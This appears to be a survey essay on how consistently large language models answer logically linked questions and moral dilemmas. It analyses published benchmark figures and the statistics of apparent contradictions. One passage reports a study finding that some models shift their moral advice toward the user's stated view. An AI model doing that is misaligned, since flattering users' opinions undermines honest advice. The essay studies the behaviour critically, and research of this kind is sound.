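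In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen describe CRTBench, which has 350 "families" of questions, each made up of a base question and four reformulations. One base question is whether the ground is wet, given that it is raining and that "if it is raining, then the ground is wet". A reformulation might replace the rule with its contrapositive, or change the question to whether the ground is not wet, which changes the correct answer from yes to no. Gu and Chen count a family as consistent only if the model answers all five questions correctly.

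GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9 per cent of the base questions correctly but was consistent on only 60.3 per cent of the families. GPT-5.4 had the same base accuracy and 86.6 per cent consistency. o4-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, was the most consistent at 96.9 per cent, with 98.6 per cent base accuracy. Gu and Chen collected these answers in April 2026, at temperature zero for every model except o4-mini, which has no temperature setting.

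### Which logical forms fail?

In CRTBench, changes in grammar cause few errors, while changes that add or move a "not" cause many, at least in the weaker model. The table gives the published rates by form, with reasoning turned off for the two GPT-5.4 models.

| Reformulation | Illustration | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrapositive | "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining" | 72.4% | 93.8% | 98.6% |
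| Double negation | "Is it not the case that the ground is not wet?" | 84.6% | 93.1% | 98.0% |
| Quantifier rewrite | "Not all are" for "some are not" | 90.0% | 91.7% | 90.0% |
| Negation flip | "Is the ground not wet?" | 94.6% | 98.6% | 99.1% |
| Passive voice | "Is the ground made wet?" | 98.7% | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| De Morgan | "Not A and not B" for "neither A nor B" | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These rates seem to measure agreement with the base answer, although Gu and Chen define them as the share of families in which the model answered both the base question and the reformulation correctly. Under that definition, no rate could be higher than the model's accuracy on the base questions alone, but some are. For example, o4-mini has 99.1 per cent on negation flips and 98.6 per cent on base questions. The two measures differ little for the models in the table, which get nearly every base question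 right.

Stacked negations were the hardest category for GPT-5.4. It failed half of the families of questions such as "Is it not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals?" Some of these failures may reflect the ambiguity of negative questions rather than difficulty with the logic. The contrapositive errors are harder to excuse because the prompt includes both the rule and the fact that it is raining, so the model needs only one step of reasoning.

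The evidence on longer chains of inference is mixed. GPT-5.4 was consistent on all 50 CRTBench families that require several steps, but failure rates in ECF-Bench depended on the number of steps in an inference. This is probably because CRTBench states the whole chain in every prompt, while ECF-Bench presents the conclusion without the premises the model affirmed earlier, so the model has to connect them itself.

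Models can contradict themselves even on simple tasks. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, tested models on comparing points on a line or a plane and on reasoning about family trees. All the smaller models were highly inconsistent, and DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini were better but still not fully consistent.

Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, asked models to label a hypothesis and its negation as "true", "false" or "unknown". The models sometimes gave two labels that could not both be right. They also sometimes failed by answering "unknown" when the premises settled the matter.

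A test from medicine has nearly the same structure as the tenant example. Researchers who review clinical trials answer detailed questions about how each trial was run, and fixed rules turn the answers into a judgment about the risk of bias. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) compares the judgment a model gives directly with the one the rules derive from its answers. In one of the five areas of assessment, only the derived judgment was correct in 196 of GPT-5.1's cases, and only the direct judgment was correct in 91. In another area, only the direct judgment was correct in 384 cases, and only the derived judgment was correct in 11. The two judgments disagree in all of these cases, whichever one was correct.

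### Do the gaps exceed what independent errors would produce?

CRTBench and ConsistencyBench both report a gap between accuracy and consistency, but they calculate it differently. In CRTBench, the 38.6-point gap for GPT-5.4-mini is the share of families (135 of 350) in which it got the base question right and at least one reformulation wrong. ConsistencyBench subtracts a rate for whole sets from a rate for single questions, so its gap would grow with the size of the sets even if the model were equally accurate on every question.

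If GPT-4.1's errors on ConsistencyBench were independent and equally likely on every question, it would get every question right in about 49 per cent of sets (0.83^3.86, given 83 per cent accuracy and an average of 3.86 questions per set). The reported consistency rate of 46.7 per cent is within sampling error of this, which suggests that a set may count as consistent only if every answer is correct.

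If "consistent" means only that the answers can all be true together, the result is worse for the model, because some sets with wrong answers would also count as consistent. For example, a model with 83 per cent accuracy and independent errors would judge the true statements "all A are B", "all B are C" and "all A are C" all correctly 57 per cent of the time. It would contradict itself only 12 per cent of the time, by accepting the first two and rejecting the third. On either definition, GPT-4.1's verdicts seem no more consistent than if it had judged each question independently.

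If errors were independent and equally likely on every question, the gap could not exceed about 46 points for sets of this size, but the largest gap in ConsistencyBench was 57 points. One possible explanation is that each set contains a question much harder than the rest. For example, a model that gets three questions right 97 per cent of the time and the fourth only 20 per cent of the time has an average accuracy of 78 per cent, but it gets all four right only 18 per cent of the time.

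*ClosureBench* (2026) gives a real example of this with newer models. It tests whether a model can tell when missing information means "false" and when it means "unknown". If a guest list is complete, anyone not on it was not invited, but if it may be incomplete, their absence proves nothing. ("Closure" here means this assumption of completeness, not deductive closure.) Each core scenario comes in three versions with different assumptions. One fixed baseline scored 90 per cent overall without getting all three versions of any core scenario right. DeepSeek Pro scored 93.6 per cent overall and got all three right in 77.4 per cent of core scenarios. Because the versions have different premises, a model that gets one wrong has not necessarily contradicted itself.

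CRTBench allows a better comparison because rates are available for each form of question. If GPT-5.4-mini's errors were independent, its consistency rate for a family with the four most common reformulations would be 0.989 × 0.724 × 0.846 × 0.946 × 0.987, or about 57 per cent. Averaging over the benchmark's mix of reformulations raises this to 59 per cent. The table gives the corresponding estimate for each model Gu and Chen tested.

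| Model | Base accuracy | Consistency expected from independent errors | Reported consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 59% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 74% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 84% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 74% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 75% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 82% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 93% | 96.9% |

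GPT-5.4-mini's large gap is almost exactly what independent errors would produce. Its difficulty with contrapositives and double negations can explain the contradictions, without any further failure to connect its answers. Most of the other models did clearly better than the independent-error estimate, so each model's mistakes tend to fall in the same families. This does not show that a model's answers depend on one another, because some families are harder than others. For example, 25 of the 47 families that GPT-5.4 failed with reasoning off were about nested negation.

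The baseline for the failure rate in ECF-Bench is the model's error rate on conclusions. If the failure rate counts only suites in which the model affirmed the premises, a model that judged conclusions independently of those premises would fail as often as it gets such conclusions wrong in general. GPT-4's failure rate of 18.7 per cent is therefore what one would expect from a model that ignored the premises and judged 81 per cent of conclusions correctly. A tester could check whether the premises made any difference by comparing this rate with the error rate in suites where the model rejected a premise.

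Salla and colleagues report low consistency scores, even though a set of judgments can be consistent without every answer being correct. When their five main models answered each question directly, accuracy was 74 to 80 per cent and 46 to 56 per cent of the judgment sets were consistent. A single answer can make a set inconsistent because the check includes the facts in the case file as well as the model's verdicts. If the file implies that a meeting is on Tuesday and the model denies it, the set fails even if the model's verdicts are compatible with each other. The score therefore combines contradictions of the file with contradictions between answers. The paper's figures also disagree in places. DeepSeek-R1's baseline is 80 per cent accuracy and 56 per cent consistency in one table, but 68 and 62 per cent in another.

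### Does more reasoning help?

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models have a setting for how much they reason before they answer. When Gu and Chen raised it from "none" to "high", GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency rose from 60.3 to 85.4 per cent, and its rate on contrapositives rose from 72.4 to 94.5 per cent. GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6 per cent. It failed 47 families at each setting, but they were mostly different kinds of families:

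| Category (50 families each) | Inconsistent, no reasoning | Inconsistent, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | 25 | 3 |
| Conditional fallacies | 8 | 1 |
| Propositional logic | 7 | 0 |
| Syllogisms | 3 | 3 |
| Quantifiers ("all", "some") | 4 | 40 |
| De Morgan's laws | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-step inference | 0 | 0 |

Extra reasoning removed most of GPT-5.4's errors with negation and conditionals, but it made the model answer "cannot be determined" far too often on questions about quantifiers ("all" and "some"). The model gave that answer to five of the 250 quantifier questions without reasoning and to 119 with high reasoning. It was never the correct answer, and accuracy on these questions fell from 98.0 to 52.4 per cent.

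All of the model's errors on quantifier questions were abstentions, so it never answered yes where it should have answered no, or the reverse, in any of the 40 families. If abstentions did not count against consistency, GPT-5.4 would be consistent on at least 98 per cent of all families with high reasoning, but possibly on as few as 88 per cent without reasoning. Its measured score is the same 86.6 per cent in both settings, probably because reasoning made its answers more consistent but less complete. A user who needs an answer may still find the high-reasoning version worse.

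Chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to think step by step, had much less effect in CRTBench, where GPT-5.4-mini gained 1.4 points and GPT-5.4 gained nothing. In Salla and colleagues' experiments, it raised the consistency rate by four points in each of the five main models, and accuracy by three or four. Models also had fewer failures on ECF-Bench with chain-of-thought prompting.

The type of inference may also affect how often models contradict themselves. *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries* reports that chain-of-thought prompting reduced contradictions in deductive questions but increased them in abductive ones, which ask for the most likely explanation of some facts. Deduction has fixed rules that a model can apply step by step. In abduction, several explanations can fit the same facts, so longer reasoning may give the model more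 chances to settle on a different one each time.

### Can models recognise contradictions?

A model might contradict itself because it cannot detect that its answers conflict, or because it never compares them. LogiConBench helps separate these explanations because most of its tasks put all the statements in one prompt. It tests fourteen models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

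The first task is to decide whether the labels on a set of statements conflict. GPT-5 was right 90 per cent of the time with two statements and 88 per cent with five. Other models had strong biases. With five statements, Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted almost every list as consistent, so it judged 95 per cent of the consistent lists correctly but only 2 per cent of the inconsistent ones. Claude Sonnet 4 had the opposite bias, judging 34 per cent of the consistent lists and 94 per cent of the inconsistent ones correctly.

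Some of the low scores may reflect the prompt more than the models' logic. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with five statements rose from 57 to 87 per cent when the prompt included three examples. Without examples, GPT-4o scored between 31 and 35 per cent, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, which suggests that it misunderstood the task or gave unreadable answers.

The second task is to list every pattern of labels that does not conflict. *LogiConBench* reports that GPT-5, the best model, produced the exact list 34 per cent of the time on average, even when given examples and explanations of the reasoning. It succeeded 41 per cent of the time with two statements, which have four patterns to check, and 16 per cent of the time with five statements, which have 32. Most of the other models scored below 1 per cent. Replacing the content with common-sense or counterfactual statements made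 little difference.

The third task comes closer to testing a model's own commitments. The model must generate new statements consistent with several groups of given facts. GPT-5's consistency fell from 83 per cent with two groups to 38 per cent with five. Grok 4 Fast did best with five groups, at 43 per cent. Formatting may explain part of GPT-5's fall, because the share of its output that the researchers' software could process also dropped, from 100 to 66 per cent.

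GPT-5 can therefore usually spot a conflict among a few statements when asked to look for one. So if it contradicts itself across separate sessions, this may be because it never compares its answers.

### Testing consistency without right answers

Most of these benchmarks mix consistency with accuracy. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* by writing multiple-choice questions on which every option is acceptable, so a model cannot fail through ignorance. They then tested whether the model's belief stayed the same as the conversation continued.

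Tsujimura and colleagues found that size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematical text improved belief consistency but also increased the number of logical failures. They conclude that keeping the same belief and appearing consistent on the surface are not necessarily linked. If so, a model could give the same answer throughout a conversation while its stated reasoning for that answer gets worse.

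In *Flip It and Reverse It*, Smith (2026) tested four models on everyday decisions that rarely have a single right answer, changing the order of the options and swapping the premise with the conclusion the model had chosen. The models were fully consistent in 46 to 66 per cent of cases. All four were more consistent when the link between premise and conclusion was more plausible. Smith suggests this is because their training text contains more examples of common relationships.

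Smith's second change, swapping the premise and the conclusion, is a weaker test of logic than the first. A swap keeps the meaning only if both statements are also negated, as in a contrapositive. Someone who carries an umbrella because it is raining need not think that an umbrella is good evidence of rain. Some of the changed verdicts that Smith counts as inconsistent might therefore be reasonable, especially when the premise and conclusion are only loosely linked.

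### How well do the remedies work?

*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* proposes "consistency-guided decoding", which finds contradictions among a model's answers to related questions and repairs them without further training. It finds them using natural language inference, a technique that classifies whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Across seventeen models, the method raised the share of consistent answer sets by an average of 6.6 percentage points. GPT-4o gained the most, at 19.7 points.

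Individual accuracy also rose, by 2.8 points on average, and this may account for most of the improvement. At GPT-4.1's level of accuracy, a rise from 83.0 to 85.8 per cent would by itself increase the chance of getting a whole set right by six to seven points, if errors are independent. The same rise from 70 per cent would increase it by about four points. The method could still be useful, since a detected contradiction suggests that at least one answer is wrong. But the average gain does not show that the method makes answers more coherent than their accuracy would predict.

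Huang and colleagues' remedy, which has a similar name, is narrower. It applies to a hypothesis and its negation. The correct relationship between the two answers is known in advance, so there is no need to work out which questions are related.

*Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* tests two remedies that need no logic software. One is to ask the same question several times. The other is to recap the earlier premises in the prompt before asking about the conclusion. Together they cut violations roughly in half for the best models, with GPT-4's rate falling from 18.7 to 9.1 per cent. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the size of the effect may differ in current models.

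The recap of earlier verdicts partly turns separate sessions into a joint one, and whoever writes it must know which ones matter. This is easy in a benchmark, where each suite comes with its premises. In ordinary use, software would have to search a long history of conversations for relevant verdicts, and it could not recap answers the model had given to someone else. GPT-4 denied conclusions that followed from the premises even when the prompt restated them, so some of its failures were due to errors of inference rather than missing context.

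## Can moral and other evaluative verdicts be tested in the same way?

Tests of logic and fact link questions by rules that few people would dispute. But moral verdicts usually conflict only under a further moral principle, which a model may reject. Suppose a model answers that a heavy drinker is responsible for his kidney disease but should have the same chance of a transplant as anyone else. These verdicts contradict each other only if responsibility for an illness weakens a patient's claim to treatment, and people disagree about whether it does.

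### Asking about the principle

A tester can handle this by putting the principle on the agenda, as Mongin does with a linking rule:

- p: The patient is responsible for his illness.
- m: Patients who are responsible for their illness should have lower priority for treatment.
- r: This patient should have lower priority for treatment.

A model that answers yes, no, no is consistent. Only yes, yes, no is inconsistent, because a patient could have lower priority for some other reason, such as a poor chance of surviving the operation. This makes the test lenient, and a model that chose each answer by coin toss would pass 88 per cent of the time. The test is stricter if it compares two patients who differ only in the behaviour that may have caused the illness. Then r holds exactly when p and m both hold, as in the tenant example, and the same model would pass only half the time.

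In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) used pairs of patients who both need a kidney. In each pair, only Patient B has a history of drinking, smoking, drug use or poor diet. They tested twelve models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of nineteen configurations. They compared the models' answers with those of people in an earlier study.

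On a five-point scale, the models rated Patient B's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 on average and people rated it at 4.42, but the two groups made very different decisions. When they could give the kidney to A, give it to B or decide at random, 67.6 per cent of people chose A. Models chose A only 9.4 per cent of the time with reasoning and 24.7 per cent without, and usually chose the random option.

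The researchers also asked whether it would be unfair to decide on the basis of Patient B's behaviour, which comes close to asking about m. On a seven-point scale, models agreed that it would be unfair (5.6 on average), while people were close to neutral (3.9). In most cases where a reasoning model rated B highly responsible but still chose at random, the model acknowledged the responsibility in its written reasoning and then set it aside for the sake of fairness. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the models are "internally consistent" and hold a different principle from most people. The models answered in joint sessions, so they could have adjusted their fairness ratings to fit their earlier choices. But the results were much the same when the researchers asked each question in isolation.

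This is good evidence that the typical pattern is yes, no, no. But the published figures are averages, so they don't show how often each individual set of judgments was consistent. For example, Llama 4 Scout almost always gave the kidney to A. If it also rated that choice as unfair, its answers were at least in tension, though someone could think a choice unfair and still think it right on balance. A count of the sessions in which it gave both answers would be more informative than the average rating.

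Hosseini and colleagues also describe these results as a failure to translate moral knowledge into action. That description is accurate only if responsibility should affect who gets the kidney, and they say there is no consensus on this.

### How a model can escape the charge

If a model is also asked about the principle, it can escape any charge of incoherence by rejecting it. A model that accepts the principle can still cite a relevant difference between two cases. With reasoning off, Claude Haiku decided at random in every kidney and lung cancer trial, but gave the treatment to the non-smoker in 85 per cent of hip replacement trials. These verdicts may be consistent, because smoking contributed to the disease in the kidney and lung cases, while in the hip case it was unrelated to the disease but made recovery from surgery harder. A model could reasonably hold that a patient's habits should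 count when they affect how well the treatment will work, but not as grounds for blame.

Most moral principles also have exceptions. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, give the example of someone who has promised to meet a friend for coffee. They should normally keep the promise, but not if they learn on the way that their child has had a medical emergency. "People should keep their promises" and "you should break this one" are therefore compatible on any sensible reading of the first. Exceptions also complicate tests that compare a model's abstract principles with its judgments about particular cases. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nunes and colleagues that found gaps between the two and called them "moral hypocrisy". Such a gap is a contradiction only if the principle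 was meant to hold without exception.

Each of these escapes commits the model to a new claim. If Claude Haiku's defence is that smoking matters when it affects recovery, the tester can add that claim to the agenda and describe a kidney patient whose smoking would endanger the transplant. The tester can also ask about the principle in several separate sessions. A model that rejects it when judging a smoker and accepts it when judging a drinker has contradicted itself, unless it can name a relevant difference between smoking and drinking. The process may never end, though, and if the model adds an exception for every awkward case, its principle will eventually fit its verdicts without explaining any of them.

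Another approach is to assign the model a single ethical stance. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) does this, then presents scenarios that differ only slightly, translates the answers into logical statements and counts contradictions between pairs. Because the model can no longer reject the stance, this is a test of logical coherence. However, it measures how well a model applies a stance it was given, not whether its verdicts fit together without one. Comparing answers in pairs also misses conflicts that appear only when three are taken together.

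### Sensitivity to wording and format

Most studies of moral consistency present the same dilemma in different ways and count how often the verdict changes. This method avoids disputed principles because it assumes only that the same case deserves the same verdict. It therefore measures the stability of verdicts rather than their coherence across related questions.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B assigned the blame to the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or asked for more information. The researchers then edited the posts without changing the underlying conflict. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5 per cent of verdicts,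 which is no more than the models' disagreement with themselves on unedited posts. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3 per cent.

The format of the question also affected the verdicts. The researchers asked for the verdict before or after the explanation, or moved the instructions to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). Verdicts agreed across these formats only 67.6 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.55. Kappa is agreement rescaled for chance. Given these two figures, chance alone would produce about 28 per cent agreement.

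When the researchers gave no instructions and let the models respond freely, about half of the verdicts on unedited posts changed. Some of that difference may come from the labelling, because another model had to sort the free-form answers into the five categories. Two people who did the same sorting agreed on only 66 per cent of the answers in a sample with many borderline cases.

Even in these tests, a changed verdict is not always a mistake. One narrator had tried to talk his anxious girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea. The original post ended by asking whether he was in the wrong, and three of the four models blamed no one. When the researchers replaced the question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him. The events were the same, but a narrator's lack of self-doubt could be evidence about how he behaved. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that models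 may be right to respond to such edits. It is harder to find a moral reason for a verdict to change when the only difference is that the explanation comes before it.

Tennant and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran 48,000 simulated conversations about 200 dilemmas with GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Gemini models. A simulated user described a dilemma, gave one argument for an action and one against it, and asked what to do. Swapping the order of the arguments flipped the advice between "do it" and "don't" in 13 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Presenting the arguments in separate messages instead of together flipped it in 10 to 24 per cent. The models tended to favour whichever argument came last. They ignored irrelevant remarks about the weather and changed their advice when the user mentioned a relevant new fact.

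Results from older models mostly reflect the format of multiple-choice questions. Zhou, Guo and colleagues, in *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models*, offered twelve models two possible actions, then swapped the order of the options, their labels or both. The models chose the same action 84.8 per cent of the time when one was clearly right and 60.7 per cent when neither was, compared with the 50 per cent expected from choosing at random. In the harder scenarios, Llama 2 13B tended to pick option B whichever action it described, so its score varied by almost 80 percentage points with the type of swap and is weak evidence of the model's moral views.

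### Personality questionnaires

Personality questionnaires contain items that are scored in opposite directions, but agreeing with two such items is not necessarily a contradiction. In *CAPE* (2025), by Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, models rate how accurately 120 statements describe them. Agreeing with "Love to daydream" raises a model's score for openness, and agreeing with "Do not like poetry" lowers it. But a person can enjoy daydreaming and dislike poems. The two items are linked only by a statistical tendency among people, so agreeing with both is unusual at most. A test of logical coherence would need true opposites, such as "I like poetry" and "I do not like poetry".

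The usual scoring method would also hide a contradiction. It reverses the five-point scale for the negative items and then averages the scores. A model that answered "very accurate" to both poetry statements would score 5 on one and 1 on the other, for an average of 3, the same as a model that answered "neither accurate nor inaccurate" to both.

*CAPE* tests the stability of answers. Sandhan and colleagues gave seven models the questionnaire three times under slightly different conditions and measured how similar the three sets of answers were. They did not compare opposed items. Joint sessions generally produced more stable answers than separate ones. When the researchers reworded the answer options, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same answer all three times on 12 per cent of items in separate sessions and on 70 per cent in joint sessions. They think the earlier answers serve as examples for the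 later ones. That makes the answers more alike from run to run, but it does not show that the answers within a run are consistent with one another.

### Transitivity, order and negation

Preferences are easier to test for coherence because linking rules such as transitivity are formal, and a tester can apply them without knowing what makes one option better than another. *Aligning with Logic* defines three scores for a model that compares items in pairs:

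- Transitivity is the share of sampled groups of items in which the model's preferences contain no cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.
- Commutativity is the share of pairs for which the model picks the same item when the tester reverses the order of presentation.
- Negation invariance is the share of pairs for which the model reverses its answer when the tester reverses the question, for example from "which is better?" to "which is worse?"

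Transitivity and negation invariance test logical coherence, while commutativity tests sensitivity to presentation. The ten models judged which of two summaries was more coherent, which document was more relevant to a query and which event came first, none of which is a moral question. On the summaries, 82 to 96 per cent of groups of five were free of cycles, depending on the model, compared with 12 per cent for random answers. Commutativity ranged from 53 to 78 per cent and negation invariance from 49 to 85 per cent, where chance is 50 per cent for both.

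The high transitivity scores may be misleading. If the tester shows each pair in a fixed order and a model always picks the first item, its choices form a perfect ranking that reflects only the order of presentation. Such a model would score 100 per cent on transitivity and zero on commutativity. A weaker version of this bias could explain why Mistral 7B scored 95 per cent on transitivity but only 60 per cent on commutativity. A tester should therefore check commutativity before drawing conclusions from transitivity.

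When the models reasoned step by step, transitivity on the summaries fell for all ten, in one case from 88 to 43 per cent. *Aligning with Logic* suggests that models may apply a different standard to each comparison when they reason at greater length. This would be a serious problem for moral comparisons, which can involve several values. A model that preferred A to B for its honesty, B to C for its kindness and C to A for its fairness would have a defensible reason for each choice, but its preferences would be circular. The models in this study are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

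### Does a stable preference lie behind the answers?

*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) applied a similar idea to moral questions, using a method economists developed to study shoppers. If a shopper buys apples when pears of the same price are available, the purchase reveals a preference for apples. If the shopper later buys pears when apples cost no more, there may be no stable preference that explains both choices. The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out such reversals, including longer cycles. Choices satisfy the axiom exactly when someone maximising a fixed measure of value could have made them.

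Seror used five questions, including whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings and whether it is acceptable to use personal data without consent for a large benefit to society. In each of 161 rounds, a model had to choose from a list of 100 combinations of answers, each on a scale from 0 to 5. The list changed each round to impose different trade-offs, so that more agreement on one question might require less on another. Seror did not require perfect consistency, because a model's ideal combination might not be on the list. He compared each model's consistency with that of random choices from the same lists.

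Seven of the 39 models were more consistent than 95 per cent of the random data sets, and two of those seven were more consistent than 99 per cent. If all the models had chosen at random, about two would have passed the 95 per cent threshold on average. So at least some models seem to have stable preferences, but 30 of the 39 did not reach even the 90 per cent threshold.

This test of logical coherence requires no particular moral principle, so passing it shows little about morality. Seror estimated that the seven models' ideal answers lay between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the midpoint of 2.5. A model that always picked the combination nearest the middle would have a perfectly stable preference for neutral answers. Seror also warns that a consistent model may only be imitating the moral language in its training text.

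### Is coherence a mark of moral competence?

Tennant and colleagues argue that consistent verdicts are necessary for sound moral reasoning. They compare a model that changes its verdict when the arguments come in a different order to one that answers 3 + 1 = 4 but 1 + 3 = 5. The second model's answers are enough to show that it cannot add. The comparison is persuasive when the change should not affect the verdict, and it lets researchers find faults without deciding which moral answers are right. But consistency does not show that a model's moral reasoning is sound, because a model could give the same bad advice every time.

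In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that researchers pay too much attention to verdicts of any kind. They surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that all but one judged models by their verdicts. Almost all the papers also used scenarios in which the author had already picked out the morally relevant facts. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar describe this as doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and testing it on the rest. A competent adviser has to notice what matters among irrelevant details, recognise when information is missing and give reasons that support the verdict. None of the 69 papers checked whether the reasons a model gave were the real basis for its verdict.

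The kidney study partly addresses this criticism because the researchers read the models' reasoning. But written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its decision, and the scenarios still presented Patient B's habits as the only fact to consider.

Snoswell and colleagues list consistency across morally similar situations as one of four marks of a reasonable agent, along with acceptable verdicts, adequate reasons and reasonable mistakes. Consistency makes an agent predictable, which helps people who disagree about morality to cooperate with it. They mainly criticise scoring models against the majority view of a group of people, citing List and Pettit's theorem. If the group's majority verdicts on linked questions are inconsistent, a coherent model cannot match all of them, so the benchmark would penalise it.

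The sharper disagreement is about whether a model should adapt to its users. Tennant and colleagues count it as a fault when a model's advice moves towards the user's stated view, and they found a small but measurable shift of this kind in GPT-5.4 Pro and both Gemini models. Snoswell and colleagues want users and communities to be able to steer models, within reason, towards their own moral frameworks. A model that adapts well in this way will give different users conflicting verdicts on the same case.

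The two demands are compatible if steering changes the principles a model applies and not just its conclusion. Suppose a user says that personal responsibility should affect who gets a transplant. A steerable model can adopt that principle, give the kidney to Patient A and apply the same principle to the next patient. If the user says only that A should get the kidney, a model that agrees but still calls the choice unfair has deferred to the user without changing its principles. Both responses give A the kidney, so a test can distinguish them only if it also includes questions about the principle.

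## How much apparent incoherence is random variation?

If a tester asks each question once and the answers contradict each other, the contradiction may be due to chance, because the model's answers are sampled. The tester can check by asking each question many times and calculating the yes-rate, the share of samples in which the model accepts a proposition.

Suppose a model has a yes-rate of 0.9 for p ("The tenant broke the lease") and 0.1 for ¬p. These rates fit together perfectly, because the model accepts p exactly as often as it rejects ¬p. But if the tester asks about p in one session and ¬p in another, the answers can still clash in two ways:

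- The model answers yes to both with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.
- The model answers no to both with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

Clashes total 18 per cent. In half of them, the model answers no to both a claim and its negation, which is a contradiction only if answering no to a claim means accepting its negation.

If a model answers yes to p at rate a and to ¬p at rate 1 − a, the clash rate is 2a(1 − a), which peaks at 50 per cent when a is 0.5. Two answers to p itself would differ at the same rate, so a tester can measure this baseline by repeating the question.

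The philosophy paper *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that when a model answers the same question differently on two runs, nothing in the context explains the difference. How often this happens depends on the yes-rate, the share of runs in which the model answers yes. At a yes-rate of 0.5, half of all pairs of answers disagree, but at 0.999 only about one pair in 500 does.

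### Three coherent views

With three linked questions, sampling can produce contradictions even when everything behind the answers is coherent. Suppose that a model's answers about the tenant always come from one of three views, each equally likely:

| View | p: broke the lease | q: serious | r: eviction justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |

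All three views satisfy the linking rule that r holds exactly when p and q both hold. (View C again requires q to be about the tenant's conduct.) If the tester asks all three questions in one session and the model keeps to one view, its answers never contradict each other. In separate sessions, each answer may come from a different view.

Two of the three views include a yes to p, so its yes-rate is 2/3. The yes-rate is also 2/3 for q, and it is 1/3 for r. Since the sessions are separate, the probabilities multiply, and the model answers yes to both p and q with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The three answers are inconsistent if the verdict on r doesn't match:

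- Yes to both p and q, but no to r: 4/9 × 2/3 = 8/27.
- No to at least one of p and q, but yes to r: 5/9 × 1/3 = 5/27.

The total is 13/27, or about 48 per cent, which is barely better than the 50 per cent a model would get by tossing a coin for every answer. The most common row of answers is "yes, yes, no", at 8/27 or about 30 per cent, although it matches none of the three views. Each view appears only 4/27 of the time, or about 15 per cent.

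The same reasoning gives a formula for any model tested on this agenda in separate sessions. If the yes-rates for p, q and r are a, b and c, the probability of an inconsistent row is ab(1 − c) + (1 − ab)c.

### Stable but inconsistent

A model that always answers "yes, yes, no" has yes-rates of 1, 1 and 0, so the formula gives an inconsistency rate of 100 per cent. Repeating the questions would not reveal this inconsistency, because the model would give the same answers each time.

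In a typical check of stability, Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2025, *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*) asked four models to rate 144 conditional statements, such as "If Nicole sunbathes on the beach, then she will get sunburned", from 0 to 100. Each model rated every statement five times at temperature 1. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings due to differences between statements rather than between runs, was between 0.75 and 0.98. This is good evidence that the ratings were not mostly noise, but a model that gave the same incompatible ratings on every run would score just as well.

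### What separate sessions cannot show

For fixed prompts, answers from separate sessions are independent, so how often they conflict depends only on the yes-rate for each question. Very different models can therefore look identical when each question is asked in a separate session. The three models below each have yes-rates of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 on the three questions, but they answer differently when asked all three in one session.

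| Answers in a joint session | Inconsistent in joint sessions | Inconsistent in separate sessions |
|---|---|---|
| View A, B or C, each a third of the time | 0% | 48% |
| Each answer drawn without regard to the others | 48% | 48% |
| "Yes, yes, no" two-thirds of the time, "no, no, yes" one-third | 100% | 48% |

The tester also gains nothing by counting contradictions between separate sessions. With 100 samples per question, the tester could arrange the answers in 100 rows, with one answer to each question per row, and count the inconsistent rows. For these yes-rates, the result would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Putting the estimated yes-rates into the formula reduces the standard error to about 1.6 points, because the formula in effect uses every possible combination of the same 300 answers.

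Answers may not be independent if the service carries over information from earlier conversations or the provider changes the model during the test. A tester should turn off any memory feature and record when each answer arrived.

### What joint sessions add

Only a joint session can show whether one answer constrains the next. The tester can compare the share of inconsistent rows with the share that the formula predicts from the yes-rates in those sessions. If the observed share is clearly lower, the answers depend on one another in a way that makes them more consistent.

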